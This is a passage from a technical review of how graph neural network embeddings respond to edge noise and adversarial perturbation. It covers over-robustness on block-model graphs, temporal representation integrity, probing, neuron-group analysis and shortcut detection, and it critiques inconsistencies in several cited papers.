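The mean can hide a few nodes that move far, like the ten that switched clusters in the earlier example. This is most likely at low noise levels, since an edge change doesn't affect nodes beyond the network's reach. The variation between the five models is also worth reporting separately from the variation between damaged graphs.

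A sweep also shows whether embeddings drift further as the damage increases. *Representation Integrity in Temporal Graph Learning Methods* (Kooshafar, 2025) compared 42 scores of how closely embeddings follow a graph as it changes over time. The thesis tested the scores on graphs where communities merge gradually, nodes move abruptly or links rewire periodically. It recommends the correlation between the size of each change in the graph and the size of the resulting change in the embeddings. A high correlation is good only if the embeddings should have moved, which depends on whether the right answer changed.

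### Where such tests go wrong

Comparisons between types of noise often use unequal amounts. On Cora, deleting 5% of the edges makes 264 changes, but 264 degree-preserving swaps make 1,056, because each swap deletes two edges and adds two. Matching the deletion would take 66 swaps. *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations* (2026) accounts for this by plotting performance against the relative size of the change to the graph, then fitting a slope for each type of noise. The storage format can also matter. *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) had to remove duplicate links from its original graph before comparing it with a rewired one, which had none.

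Another fault is discarding graphs that become disconnected. When a removal disconnected an artificial network, Wei and colleagues rejected it and drew another, so their results cover only the milder cases. On the real networks, they added random edges to reconnect the pieces, which is a second perturbation. Mara and colleagues found that, under random attacks, the average F1 score was 0.651 when the graph had to stay connected and 0.612 when it could become disconnected. GNNs can embed disconnected graphs, so there is rarely a reason to exclude them.

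Studies that retrain after adding noise also need a seed baseline.

Testing a single noise level can be misleading because which type of perturbation does more damage can depend on the level. Mara and colleagues found that false links did more damage than missing ones at 10% of the edges, but less at 50%.

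## When should an embedding change?

Low drift is useful only if the embeddings still distinguish different nodes. A model that gives every node the same vector has no drift under any perturbation, but its embeddings are useless.

Trained GNNs are rarely that extreme, but all four architectures described earlier can miss a real change completely. Take six nodes with identical features, joined in a ring. If we cut two opposite edges and close each half into a triangle, every node still has two neighbours identical to itself. The embeddings don't change, so the drift is zero, even though the number of triangles has gone from 0 to 2. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Campi, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) explains that no amount of training lets an ordinary message-passing network distinguish such a pair of graphs.

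*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) searched for different inputs that produce the same activations inside a model. It found too much invariance, which it reduced with wider layers, residual connections or adversarial training. When it changed only the edges, it found no such inputs for GCN and one other model. The ring shows that such inputs exist when nodes have identical features, so the failed search is evidence only about the graphs it covered.

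### A graph model with known answers

To decide whether an embedding should have changed, we need to know whether the right answer changed. Real datasets don't provide this, because nobody relabels Cora after each deleted edge. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, therefore used artificial graphs from the contextual stochastic block model, which generates a graph in three steps:

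1. Give each node one of two classes by a fair coin toss.
2. Draw its features from a bell curve centred on its class's mean. The two means are $K$ standard deviations apart.
3. Join each pair of nodes with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't.

They chose $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$, so that a node has on average 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora.

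Because the probabilities are known, we can calculate how likely each class is for a node, given its features, its edges and the classes of the other nodes. The Bayes classifier picks the likelier class, and no other classifier is more accurate on average. If the rest of the graph is split equally between the classes, the log-odds that node $v$ belongs to class $c$ are

$$\log\frac{P(y_v=c)}{P(y_v\neq c)}=\varphi_v+w\,(s-d),\qquad w=\log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

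Here $\varphi_v$ is the evidence from the node's features, $s$ is its number of neighbours in class $c$, and $d$ is its number of neighbours in the other class. With the values above, $w=1.44$, so each neighbour multiplies or divides the odds by 4.2.

Suppose a node has three neighbours of its own class and one of the other. With $K=1$, features contribute $K^2/2=0.5$ on average, so the log-odds are $0.5+1.44\times2=3.38$. Now add neighbours from the other class:

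| False neighbours added | Log-odds | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.38 | 97% |
| 1 | 1.94 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | −0.94 | 28% |

The third edge changes the node's correct label to the other class, which is called a semantic change. Deleting a neighbour of the node's own class has the same effect as adding a false one, and Gosch and colleagues proved that no other single edge change shifts the odds towards the other class. More informative features make the correct label harder to change. With $K=5$, the same node would typically need 11 false neighbours.

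The probability falls with every edge, not only the third. An embedding that encodes how certain the answer is should therefore start to change before the label does.

### How often do ordinary budgets change the answer?

Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs of 1,000 nodes for each value of $K$. They added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time, and connected every test node to nodes of the other class. The last four columns give the percentage of test nodes whose right answer changed as a result.

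| $K$ | Bayes accuracy from features alone (%) | Bayes accuracy with edges (%) | 1 edge added | 3 edges added | As many as the node had | Two more than it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

Where edges matter for accuracy, changing a handful of them is often enough to change the answer. Many robustness studies allow at least that many changes. Some limit only the total number. In Cora, for example, a limit of 5% of the edges would allow 87 papers to be given three false neighbours each.

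These figures are for an attacker who always adds edges to nodes of the other class. Random noise changes the answer less often, because about half of the random edges in a two-class graph join nodes of the same class and strengthen the right answer.

### Models that keep the old answer

A model is over-robust at a node if it was right on the original graph and keeps the same prediction after the right answer has changed. The usual tests detect only the opposite error, where a correct prediction changes even though the right answer has not.

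To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes a prediction survives, divide by the node's number of neighbours and average over nodes. They call this $R(f)$. Then they count only the changes that leave the right answer intact, which gives $R(f,g)$, where $g$ is the Bayes classifier. The over-robust share is

$$R^{over}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

In the worked case, a model keeps its prediction through four added edges. This is justified for the first two, but by the last two the correct answer has changed or is about to, so the model's share is 50%.

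All six GNNs tested, including GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, were over-robust when the edges mattered. With $K=0.5$ and a budget equal to the node's number of neighbours, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness under a deliberately weak attack, which added neighbours of the other class with features similar to the node's own. The figure was still 11.4% under Nettack, a stronger attack that picks the edges most harmful to a simplified GCN. Correcting for over-robustness changed the ranking of models little under strong attacks, but could change it considerably under weak ones.

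Part of this over-robustness arises because the Bayes classifier uses the true classes of the neighbours, while a GNN receives only their features. In the weak attack, the false neighbours have features much like those of the node's own class, so they provide little evidence for a different prediction. The missing information also affects accuracy. With $K=0.5$, the GCN classified 71.5% of test nodes correctly, compared with 90.3% for the Bayes classifier.

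The proposed remedy, label propagation, supplies the missing labels. It starts from the known classes of the training nodes and the GNN's predicted probabilities for the others, then repeatedly mixes each node's class scores with those of its neighbours. It lowered the GCN's over-robust share from 30.3% to 20.9% and raised its accuracy to 86.1%. When the features were very informative, the GCN's accuracy fell slightly, from 96.0% to 94.7% with $K=5$, according to the detailed results, although Gosch and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. Because label propagation works on the class scores, after the classifier head, it leaves the embeddings and their drift unchanged and doesn't help a system that searches the embeddings directly.

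Gosch and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when a model classifies a newly added node. The Bayes classifier has the best possible accuracy and, by definition, changes its prediction exactly when it should. But the report still has to include accuracy, because both robustness tests count only nodes that the model classified correctly to begin with, so a classifier that always picks the less likely class would also pass them.

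### Tasks with answers that can be computed

Later papers also check whether an attack changes the right answer. *AHSG* (2024) presents an attack on GNNs and uses the Bayes classifier on artificial graphs to show that this attack changes fewer right answers than rival attacks do.

Campi and colleagues tested models on counting small patterns in a graph, such as triangles, a task that needs no probabilities. After every edge change, they recomputed the exact count from the part of the graph around that edge. They tested two architectures more powerful than ordinary message passing and scored how often an attack succeeded, from 0 to 1. For four-node rings with a diagonal, attacks on one of the architectures, I²-GNN, scored 0.72 when any edge change was allowed and 0.41 when the changes had to preserve the count. The models failed even when the right answer stayed the same. The difference between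 the two scores doesn't isolate over-robustness, because the restriction also left the attacker fewer edges to choose from.

The models also miscounted on graphs unlike those in training. Retraining only the layers after the graph embedding did not fully fix this, so the embedding itself was probably partly at fault.

*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) attached a second graph to each input graph in a way that leaves certain correct labels unchanged. A model trained on 16-node graphs still changed its prediction for at least one of these labels in 53% to 66% of the graphs it had solved perfectly, depending on the seed. A model trained on 64-node graphs did so in 16%, so much of the error came from the edited graphs being far larger than the training graphs.

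### Training for stability and difference together

*Learning node representations against perturbations* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIGNNAP, which trains GNNs to keep a node's embedding similar under slight perturbations (stability) while giving different nodes different embeddings (identifiability). The method needs no labels and works with several GNN architectures.

In each round, SIGNNAP makes two damaged copies of the graph by deleting 30% of the edges at random, and embeds both. Let $z_0^1$ and $z_0^2$ be a node's embeddings in the two copies, and let $z_1^2,\dots,z_M^2$ be the embeddings of $M=1{,}024$ randomly chosen other nodes in the second copy. Training minimises

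$$\mathcal L_1=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{\exp(z_0^1\cdot z_0^2/\tau)}{\sum_{j=0}^{M}\exp(z_0^1\cdot z_j^2/\tau)}\right]$$

plus the same expression with the copies exchanged. The constant $\tau=0.1$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Lowering the loss takes both stability and identifiability. A model that gives every node the same vector is stable, but it makes all 1,025 terms in the sum equal, so its loss is $\log 1025=6.93$. A model that tells nodes apart but gives each node unrelated vectors in the two copies does no better. If all vectors have length one, and each node's vector is the same in both copies and at right angles to every other node's, the loss falls to 0.05.

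Chen and colleagues then froze the embeddings and trained a linear classifier on them. When built on a GCN, SIGNNAP beat an ordinary supervised GCN on PubMed (81.3% against 79.2%) and on a network of Facebook pages (71.1% against 66.4%). It did much worse on Amazon Computers (74.7% against 81.2%), and on the other three datasets the difference was at most 0.6 points.

Identifiability helped most in deep GNNs. Repeated averaging over neighbours tends to make all embeddings alike (over-smoothing), which pushes a GNN towards the constant model. On the Facebook network, increasing the number of layers from 2 to 10 reduced the comparison models' accuracy from about 67% to nearly 30%, and SIGNNAP's from 72% to nearly 60%.

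To test stability, they fixed each trained model, deleted 30% of the edges ten separate times, and compared the ten resulting embeddings of each test node. SIGNNAP's average similarity was 0.946, and the three other methods scored between 0.804 and 0.915. These scores are rescaled cosine similarities, so they are hard to compare with results from other studies. SIGNNAP also had an advantage because it had trained on this kind of edge deletion. The test did not add false edges.

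Training for stability assumes that the damage leaves the right answer unchanged. For the node in the worked example with $K=1$, this is usually true of deletions. The answer changes only if the node loses all three neighbours of its own class and keeps the other one, which happens in about 2% of random draws. Training for identifiability assumes that the node's embedding should differ from those of the 1,024 other nodes. This is less reliable because some of those nodes may be ones that should have similar embeddings, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

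### Embeddings that move with the graph

In a graph that really changes over time, embeddings ought to change too. Kooshafar calls this requirement representation integrity. The recommended index takes the correlation between changes in the graph, $\Delta^G_t$, and changes in the embeddings, $\Delta^R_t$, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta^G_t=\frac{\|S_{t+1}-S_t\|_F}{\sqrt{n(n-1)}},\qquad \Delta^R_t=\frac1{2n}\sum_v\|\hat z_{v,t+1}-\hat z_{v,t}\|,\qquad I=\frac{1+\mathrm{corr}(\Delta^G,\Delta^R)}2$$

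$S_t$ is the adjacency matrix at time $t$, and $\hat z_{v,t}$ is node $v$'s embedding rescaled to length one. An index of 1 means the two series rise and fall together, and 0.5 means they are unrelated.

The 42 candidates combined three measures of change in the graph, two of change in the embeddings and seven ways of comparing them. Kooshafar chose between them by testing them on models with known behaviour. UASE and IPP were the good examples, because other researchers had proved that both give a node the same position, apart from noise, whenever it behaves the same way. The bad example was an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct each snapshot of the graph, with its snapshots shuffled in time. A candidate passed if UASE and IPP each beat the shuffled model by at least 0.25 on average, and if one of them came first in all three artificial scenarios. Six candidates passed.

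The table gives the chosen index for some of the models. For the last column, Kooshafar first rotated each snapshot's embeddings to match the next snapshot's.

| Model | Gradual merge | Abrupt move | Periodic change | Periodic change, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UASE | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| IPP | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| GAT | 0.585 | 0.503 | 0.492 | 0.542 |
| STConv (convolution over time) | 0.409 | 0.516 | 0.727 | 0.738 |
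| Autoencoder | 0.509 | 0.552 | 0.517 | 0.961 |
| Autoencoder, shuffled | 0.530 | 0.517 | 0.538 | 0.425 |

The index was chosen partly because it ranks UASE and IPP highest, so their top ranking isn't a finding. The autoencoder's result is more informative. Without rotation, the autoencoder scores about the same as its shuffled version, but with rotation it reaches 0.961 on periodic change. Its embeddings do change with the graph, but their orientation also varies from snapshot to snapshot, much as it does between training runs.

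Models with higher integrity tended to predict future links better, but not consistently. Across eight models, the rank correlations were 0.79, 0.22 and 0.67 in the three scenarios, and with so few models only the first is statistically significant. On a real network of votes in the Canadian parliament, STConv scored 0.980, while IPP and UASE scored only 0.647 and 0.616, even though both are proved to be stable and were expected to score close to 1. The validation on artificial graphs may therefore not hold for real ones.

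The index also doesn't measure which nodes moved or where they went. A model that moved every embedding in a random direction, by a distance proportional to the number of changed edges, could score close to 1. The index also counts all edges equally. Adding three neighbours of the worked node's own class changes the graph as much as adding three false ones, but only the false ones change the right answer.

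### Testing when the right answer is uncertain

Low drift is desirable only at nodes whose correct label has not changed. On a block model, researchers can calculate each node's log-odds before and after the perturbation and report drift separately for nodes whose correct label changed and nodes whose correct label did not. They can also check whether embeddings move further when the log-odds change more.

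On real graphs, the boundary is unknown. People can check whether an altered photograph still shows a cat, but they can't check a large graph by looking at it. Some attacks preserve the distribution of node degrees as a safeguard, but the right answer can still change, as it did in the rewired graph of four papers. In experiments by Gosch and colleagues on artificial graphs with a few very well-connected nodes, the safeguard made almost no difference to over-robustness.

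On real data, they could therefore only look for signs of over-robustness. On Cora-ML, a citation network related to Cora, they connected papers to others from a single wrong class until a GCN changed its prediction. For papers with one original neighbour, the median number of added edges that left the prediction unchanged was more than ten. This looks excessive, though the words in a paper may be strong enough evidence of its subject to outweigh ten citations, as they would be in a block model with a large $K$.

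Where linked nodes tend to share a label, we can avoid the problem by testing only changes that add neighbours with the node's own label or delete neighbours with other labels. Under the block model, these changes only strengthen the evidence for the right label, so a correct prediction that flips is certainly an error. However, this test can't detect over-robustness.

The right answer also depends on what a changed edge represents. If a person really makes new friends, the new links are evidence about that person. If a database error adds a false citation, the paper's subject stays the same, so a model should ideally ignore the link. A model can't distinguish these cases from the edge alone, but it can give every edge less weight if errors are common. Suppose recording errors add an additional 0.15% probability of an edge between any two nodes in the block model. Each neighbour then shifts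 the log-odds by 0.96 rather than 1.44. If the worked node's features contributed 1.2, changing the most probable class would take four false neighbours instead of the three needed in a graph without errors. A prediction that stays the same after the third edge is added is therefore over-robust in the clean graph but correct in the noisy one, so anyone designing a test has to state which graph they assume.

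## How can one test whether an embedding still means the same thing?

An embedding can move a long way without losing information, so drift doesn't show whether its meaning has changed. Testing for a change in meaning requires a measurable definition of meaning. Under one common definition, an embedding means whatever a simple classifier can predict from it, such as the subject of a paper. Another defines meaning by which classes each entry of the embedding, called a neuron, responds to.

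### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on the embeddings of a frozen GNN. If the probe predicts a property well for nodes outside its training set, the embeddings encode that property in a form a simple classifier can use. The property can be something the GNN was not trained to predict, such as a paper's age.

We can use a probe on a noisy graph in two ways. One is to fit it on the clean embeddings and apply it unchanged to the noisy ones, which tests whether the embeddings still encode the property in the same way. The other is to refit it on the noisy embeddings, which tests whether a linear classifier can still predict the property from them.

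The two can give different results, even for the four papers and the bare one-layer GIN from earlier. The probe fitted on clean embeddings picks the larger entry. One kind of damage is a text-extraction error that adds the word "query" twice to every paper, and another is false links between every pair of papers.

| Input | A | B | C | D | Clean-fitted probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
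| Original | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right |
| "Query" added twice to every paper | (2, 7) | (2, 4) | (1, 8) | (0, 6) | 2 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right |
| Every pair linked | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 of 4 at best | 2 of 4 at best |

The extra words make the probe fitted on clean embeddings classify all four papers as database papers. But the first entry of the embeddings still separates the subjects, and a refitted probe can use it. When every pair of papers is linked, the embeddings are identical, so no probe can separate the subjects.

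The result from a probe fitted on clean embeddings matters to a team that keeps its classifier head, while the result from a refitted probe matters to a team that can collect labels and train a new head. Ness and colleagues in effect refitted a probe when they retrained only the head.

A refitted probe can also succeed just because the embedding passes on the node's own features, which false edges leave intact. Comparing it with the same probe fitted to the raw features shows how much of its accuracy comes from the graph. A probe fitted to clean embeddings works only within one trained model, because another training run may order or rotate the entries differently. Both kinds of probe need labels that are still correct after the perturbation.

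### When smoothing destroys information

Averaging over neighbours can make a paper's subject easier to identify from its embedding, because it evens out the quirks of individual papers. But with too many layers, over-smoothing can also remove the differences between subjects. Geometric measures show that vectors have become more alike, but not whether the lost differences mattered.

To find out, Bao, Gonzàlez I Català and Liò (2026), in *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy*, fitted a separate linear probe to the input features and to each layer of frozen GCNs and GATs. They recorded each probe's accuracy and its normalised entropy, which measures how undecided the probe is about a node:

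$$\widetilde H(v)=-\frac1{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^C p_c(v)\log p_c(v)$$

Here $p_c(v)$ is the probability the probe gives to class $c$, and $C$ is the number of classes. The entropy is 0 when one class gets all the probability and 1 when every class gets an equal share. With seven classes, a probe that gives 90% to one class and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.26.

In four-layer GCNs, message passing raised probe accuracy and lowered entropy on Cora, did the opposite on Roman-empire, and made little difference on Amazon-Ratings. Dirichlet energy, which measures how much the vectors of linked nodes differ, fell sharply on all three graphs, even though message passing helped on Cora and hurt on Roman-empire.

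Bao and colleagues then compared the input with the last layer in 24 settings (12 datasets, each with a GCN and a GAT), averaging five runs per setting. The table shows how closely the change in each measure followed the change in probe accuracy.

| Measure | Pearson correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Probe entropy | −0.67 | −0.86 to −0.34 |
| Dirichlet energy | −0.07 | −0.41 to 0.19 |
| Mean cosine distance between nodes | 0.01 | −0.49 to 0.70 |
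| Distance between classes relative to distance within them | 0.34 | −0.09 to 0.72 |

Entropy has an advantage in this comparison because it comes from the same probe as the accuracy. The last layer also holds the class scores, so these figures don't describe the embedding that a separate head would receive. Still, the weak correlations for the two purely geometric measures are good evidence that smoothness alone doesn't reveal a loss of meaning.

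A second experiment distinguished over-smoothing from a mismatch between the aggregation scheme and the graph. It used artificial graphs with 500 nodes and ten classes, and models with 2 to 20 layers. When only 11% of edges joined nodes of the same class, entropy rose after the first layer in all 80 runs, at every depth. When 86.5% did, entropy fell after the first layer in all 20 runs with two or four layers, but tended to rise in deeper models. A rise in a deep model could therefore have either cause, so we need to check a shallow model too. If entropy also rises there, removing layers won't help, and the aggregation scheme probably has to change.

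Once the probes exist, measuring their entropy on new nodes requires no labels, so it is attractive for monitoring a deployed model. But a confident probe can be wrong. Suppose the clean-fitted probe for the four papers turns the two entries into probabilities with a softmax. It originally gives Paper A a 73% probability for neural networks, the correct topic. After the extraction error, it gives 99% for databases, and the entropy falls from 0.84 to 0.06. Someone monitoring only the entropy would conclude that the embedding had become easier to read.

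Bao and colleagues found a related weakness on real graphs. For each node, they checked whether entropy was higher at layers where the probe gave the true class less probability. In four-layer GCNs, the average rank correlation was 0.63 on datasets with high homophily and 0.13 on those with low homophily, so entropy is a poor substitute for labels when judging individual nodes in low-homophily datasets. The experiments also did not perturb the input of a trained model, so how well entropy detects damage from noise remains open.

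### Which neurons respond to which classes?

A probe combines all the entries of an embedding, so it doesn't show what any single neuron does. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, studied neurons one by one, following work on image models whose neurons detect recognisable concepts. Functional Semantic Activation Mapping (FSAM), the method that Raj and Mileo used to compare GCNs of different depths, looks for groups of neurons. It has five steps:

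1. **Record the activations.** For each layer, FSAM builds a matrix with one row per node and one column per neuron. This is the matrix of that layer's embeddings.
2. **Correlate the neurons.** For every pair of columns $a_i$ and $a_j$, it ranks the nodes by activation and computes Spearman's correlation:
$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\mathrm{rank}(a_i),\mathrm{rank}(a_j))}{\sigma_{\mathrm{rank}(a_i)}\,\sigma_{\mathrm{rank}(a_j)}}$$
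3. **Drop weak links.** A threshold removes correlations that aren't statistically significant. The rest form a graph in which the neurons are the nodes and the correlations are the edge weights.
4. **Find groups.** The Louvain method divides this graph into communities, groups of neurons with stronger links to each other than chance would produce.
5. **Relate neurons to classes.** For each class, FSAM compares a neuron's activation on nodes that the GCN assigns to the class with its activation on all other nodes.

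In the original four-paper example, the first neuron has activations (2, 2, 1, 0) and the second (1, 0, 2, 2). Their Spearman correlation is −0.89 because papers that activate one strongly tend to activate the other weakly.

The comparison in step 5 is a point-biserial correlation, an ordinary correlation in which one of the variables is yes or no. The standard formula is

$$r=\frac{\bar a_{c}-\bar a_{\neg c}}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n_c\,n_{\neg c}}{n^2}}$$

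where $\bar a_c$ and $\bar a_{\neg c}$ are the neuron's mean activations inside and outside the class, $n_c$ and $n_{\neg c}$ are the numbers of nodes in each group, and $s$ is the standard deviation over all $n$ nodes. For the first neuron and the class "neural networks", $r$ is 0.90. Raj and Mileo's formula instead uses the standard deviation within the two groups, which gives 1.5 in this example. Their version can thus exceed 1, and is not strictly a correlation.

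Step 5 uses the GCN's own predictions, although the reply to reviewers describes the classes as the true ones. If a GCN mislabels database papers as machine-learning papers, a neuron that fires on exactly the papers given that label matches the predicted class perfectly but doesn't track their real subject. A test of meaning should therefore use the true labels.

### Did deeper models get the right answers for the wrong reasons?

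Raj and Mileo trained GCNs with 32 neurons per layer on six datasets. For three of them, they report both accuracy and a correlation derived from FSAM. They interpret this correlation as a sign of overlap between the neurons of different classes.

| GCN layers | Amazon Photos: accuracy | Correlation | Coauthor CS: accuracy | Correlation | Amazon Computers: accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
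| 1 | 0.95 | 0.681 | 0.98 | 0.589 | 0.89 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.650 | 0.97 | 0.756 | 0.91 | 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.752 | 0.96 | 0.819 | 0.88 | 0.785 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.780 | 0.95 | 0.834 | 0.86 | 0.917 |

The claim that a model was right for the wrong reasons rests mainly on the Amazon Computers dataset. According to the paper's text, accuracy "slightly recovers to 89%" with four layers while the correlation rises to 0.917, so predictions improve even as the classes become harder to tell apart inside the model. But both tables that report this result list an accuracy of 0.86, below the 0.88 for three layers. If the tables are correct, accuracy falls as the supposed overlap grows, as one would expect. The 89% already appears in the first version of the manuscript, so it may be left over from earlier results.

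Raj and Mileo also interpret the two-layer model's results on the same dataset as a sign that it is right for the wrong reasons. Its accuracy rises from 0.89 to 0.91, but the correlation falls from 0.683 to 0.630. Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret this same fall as evidence that the classes remain well separated. If both a rise and a fall in the correlation can mean that the model is right for the wrong reasons, the correlation can't test that claim.

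It is also unclear what the correlation measures. The authors' reply describes it as a correlation between FSAM scores and accuracy across the four depths, but that would give one number per dataset, and the table has four. Other passages relate the overlap in neurons between two classes to the number of times the model confuses them. This would give one number per model, as in the table, but a high value would then mean that the model more often confuses classes that share more neurons, not that classes share more neurons than before. Suppose three pairs of classes share 1%, 2% and 3% of their neurons and account for 10, 20 and 30 mistakes. The correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if the pairs shared 30%, 60% and 90%.

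The mistake counts are inconclusive about the effect of depth. For Amazon Computers they are 452, 410, 397 and 406 for one to four layers, and for Amazon Photos they are 452, 410, 497 and 406. Three identical counts on two datasets of different sizes suggest a copying error. All runs also used the same seed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from variation between training runs.

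Coauthor CS provides better evidence of lost meaning. With one layer, the groups mostly make sense. One contains machine learning, data mining, language processing and AI, and another contains databases and information retrieval. With four layers, AI has its own group, while machine learning is grouped with theory, robotics and programming languages. Mistakes increase from 1,318 to 1,542. This is consistent with over-smoothing, but the damage isn't hidden, because accuracy falls too.

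Judging whether a group "makes sense" is subjective. Lia Morra, who reviewed the first version, called the concept of FSAM quality "vaguely defined" and questioned whether anyone had validated it against a reference standard. Another reviewer asked what would happen if some neurons were suppressed, and Raj and Mileo responded that they would leave this for future work. Suppressing neurons would be a more direct test, because if a group of neurons encodes machine learning, setting their activations to zero should harm predictions for machine-learning papers the most.

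A related method tests its explanations by changing the input. In *ActiMine-GNN*, Raj and Mileo convert each activation to on or off, find neurons that are often on together, and build short decision rules from these patterns. Each rule also picks out the nodes in a graph that triggered it. On artificial graphs containing either a ring or a house shape, keeping only the selected nodes (18% on average) left the GCN's prediction unchanged in 94% of the graphs that the rules covered. This shows that the selected nodes are usually enough for the prediction, but not that they are necessary, because the reported "infidelity" was calculated by subtracting the 94% from 100%, not by removing those nodes and testing again.

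### Running the test on a noisy graph

FSAM is in some ways better suited to studying noise than depth, because a frozen model has the same neurons before and after a perturbation. To compare GCNs of different depths, Raj and Mileo had to match neurons by their activation patterns. No one seems to have published a run of FSAM on perturbed graphs, although similar tests may exist under other names.

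Such a test would freeze the GCN and build the activation matrix for the clean graph and for each noisy version. It would then compare the correlations between neurons, the groups they form, and each neuron's correlation with the true classes. Nodes whose correct label has changed need separate treatment. The threshold for dropping weak links between neurons should stay fixed, or a link could disappear only because the threshold moved. Louvain can return different groups on identical input, so the test also needs repeated runs on the clean graph as a baseline.

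For the four papers, the comparison adds information that drift does not provide. Originally, the first neuron's correlation with "neural networks" and the second neuron's correlation with "databases" are both 0.90. Deleting the edge between A and C moves two embeddings but raises both correlations to 1, so the neurons track the subjects better. After the extraction error, the first neuron's correlation stays at 0.90 while the second's falls to 0.51, which shows which neuron is damaged and why a refitted probe still works.

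An embedding may keep the same information even when a single neuron changes, because other neurons may now encode it. A probe refitted to the changed embedding can check whether the information is still there. As with drift, the test should cover several trained models.

### Planting a false clue

Probes and FSAM show what an embedding encodes, but the classifier head may not use all of it. A model that labels papers correctly might rely on an irrelevant word that is common in one subject. In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) planted such a shortcut and tested whether their method could find it.

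GRAFT ranks the input features that matter most for each class. It chooses ten nodes of the class whose embeddings are spread widely, starting with the one nearest the centre. For each node, it uses Integrated Gradients, which raises the features gradually from zero to their real values and adds up their effect on the class score:

$$\mathrm{IG}[i]=x[i]\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c(\alpha x,G)}{\partial x[i]}\,d\alpha$$

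Here $x$ holds the node's features, $G$ is the graph and $f_c$ is the score for class $c$. GRAFT approximates the integral in 50 steps, then averages the absolute values over the ten nodes. A feature whose value is zero always gets an importance score of zero, so the method does not detect when a model relies on the absence of a word.

For the test, Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes of one class and 5% of all other nodes. With seven classes of equal size, seeing this feature would raise the probability of the target class from 14% to 76%. They trained a new GNN on the altered data and checked where GRAFT ranked the feature. They did this for 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, using GCNs and GATs.

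The planted feature came first in nine of the 11 main results. It came second for a GCN on Actor and third for a GCN on Squirrel, two datasets with low homophily. In a further test on Cora, it stayed among the top 20 even when each node's value had a 40% chance of being wrong. The main results come from a single seed.

The test shows that GRAFT can find a strong shortcut, but not that it can distinguish features the model uses from features that are merely common in a class. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that counting features would also have found the planted one, but they argue that GRAFT's gradients also confirm that the model uses it. A control would make this more convincing, such as a model that receives the feature but cannot use it because its weights for that feature are held at zero. GRAFT should then score the feature zero, while a frequency count would still rank it highly.

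Another experiment tested reliance more directly by removing the top 20 features per class and measuring the loss of accuracy. For a GCN on Cora, accuracy fell by 19.4 percentage points when the removed features were GRAFT's, 18.9 when they were the most frequent ones and 5.2 when they were random. GRAFT found features that mattered, but on this dataset it was hardly better than choosing the most frequent ones.

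The rankings can also vary a lot between training runs. Over five seeds, the average Jaccard similarity of the top 20 features was 0.90 for a GCN on Cora but 0.29 for a GCN on CiteSeer. If a ranking changes after retraining on noisy data, that is therefore weak evidence that the noise changed what the model relies on. High agreement can also be uninformative. For a GIN on Squirrel, the similarity was 1, but removing the features did not reduce accuracy.

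A simpler test for a frozen model is to switch the planted feature on or off in the input and count how many predictions change. If many do, the model relies on this false clue, even if its predictions were accurate on the original data. Measuring the change in the embeddings as well would show whether the clue affects them, including in directions that the head does not use.

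## How far can a changed edge move an embedding?

A stability bound is a proven upper limit on the drift that any perturbation of a given size, tested or not, can cause in a fixed model's embeddings. The largest possible drift may be far below this limit, so a high bound is not evidence that embeddings move a lot.

### One layer at a time

GIN has the simplest derivation. Let $H$ hold the vectors that enter a layer on the clean graph, and $\hat H$ those that enter it on the perturbed graph. The layer multiplies them by $P=(1+\epsilon)I+S$ and $\hat P=(1+\epsilon)I+\hat S$. Adding and subtracting $\hat PH$ splits the difference in two:

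$$PH-\hat P\hat H=(S-\hat S)H+\hat P(H-\hat H)$$

The first part comes from the changed edges in this layer. The second is movement from earlier layers, which the perturbed graph passes on. By the triangle inequality, a sum is never longer than its parts put together, so

$$\|PH-\hat P\hat H\|_F\le\|S-\hat S\|_{op}\,\|H\|_F+\|\hat P\|_{op}\,\|H-\hat H\|_F$$

The operator norm $\|\cdot\|_{op}$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Both graphs have the same input features, so in the first layer the second part is zero and the sums move by at most $\|S-\hat S\|_{op}\|X\|_F$. The MLP that follows can increase this change by a factor of at most $\lambda$, the product of the operator norms of its weight matrices.

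For the four papers, deleting edge A–C gives $\|S-\hat S\|_{op}=1$, and $\|X\|_F=2$, so the output of one layer of the bare GIN can drift by at most $1 \times 2 = 2$. The actual drift was 1.4.

### Earlier bounds from signal processing

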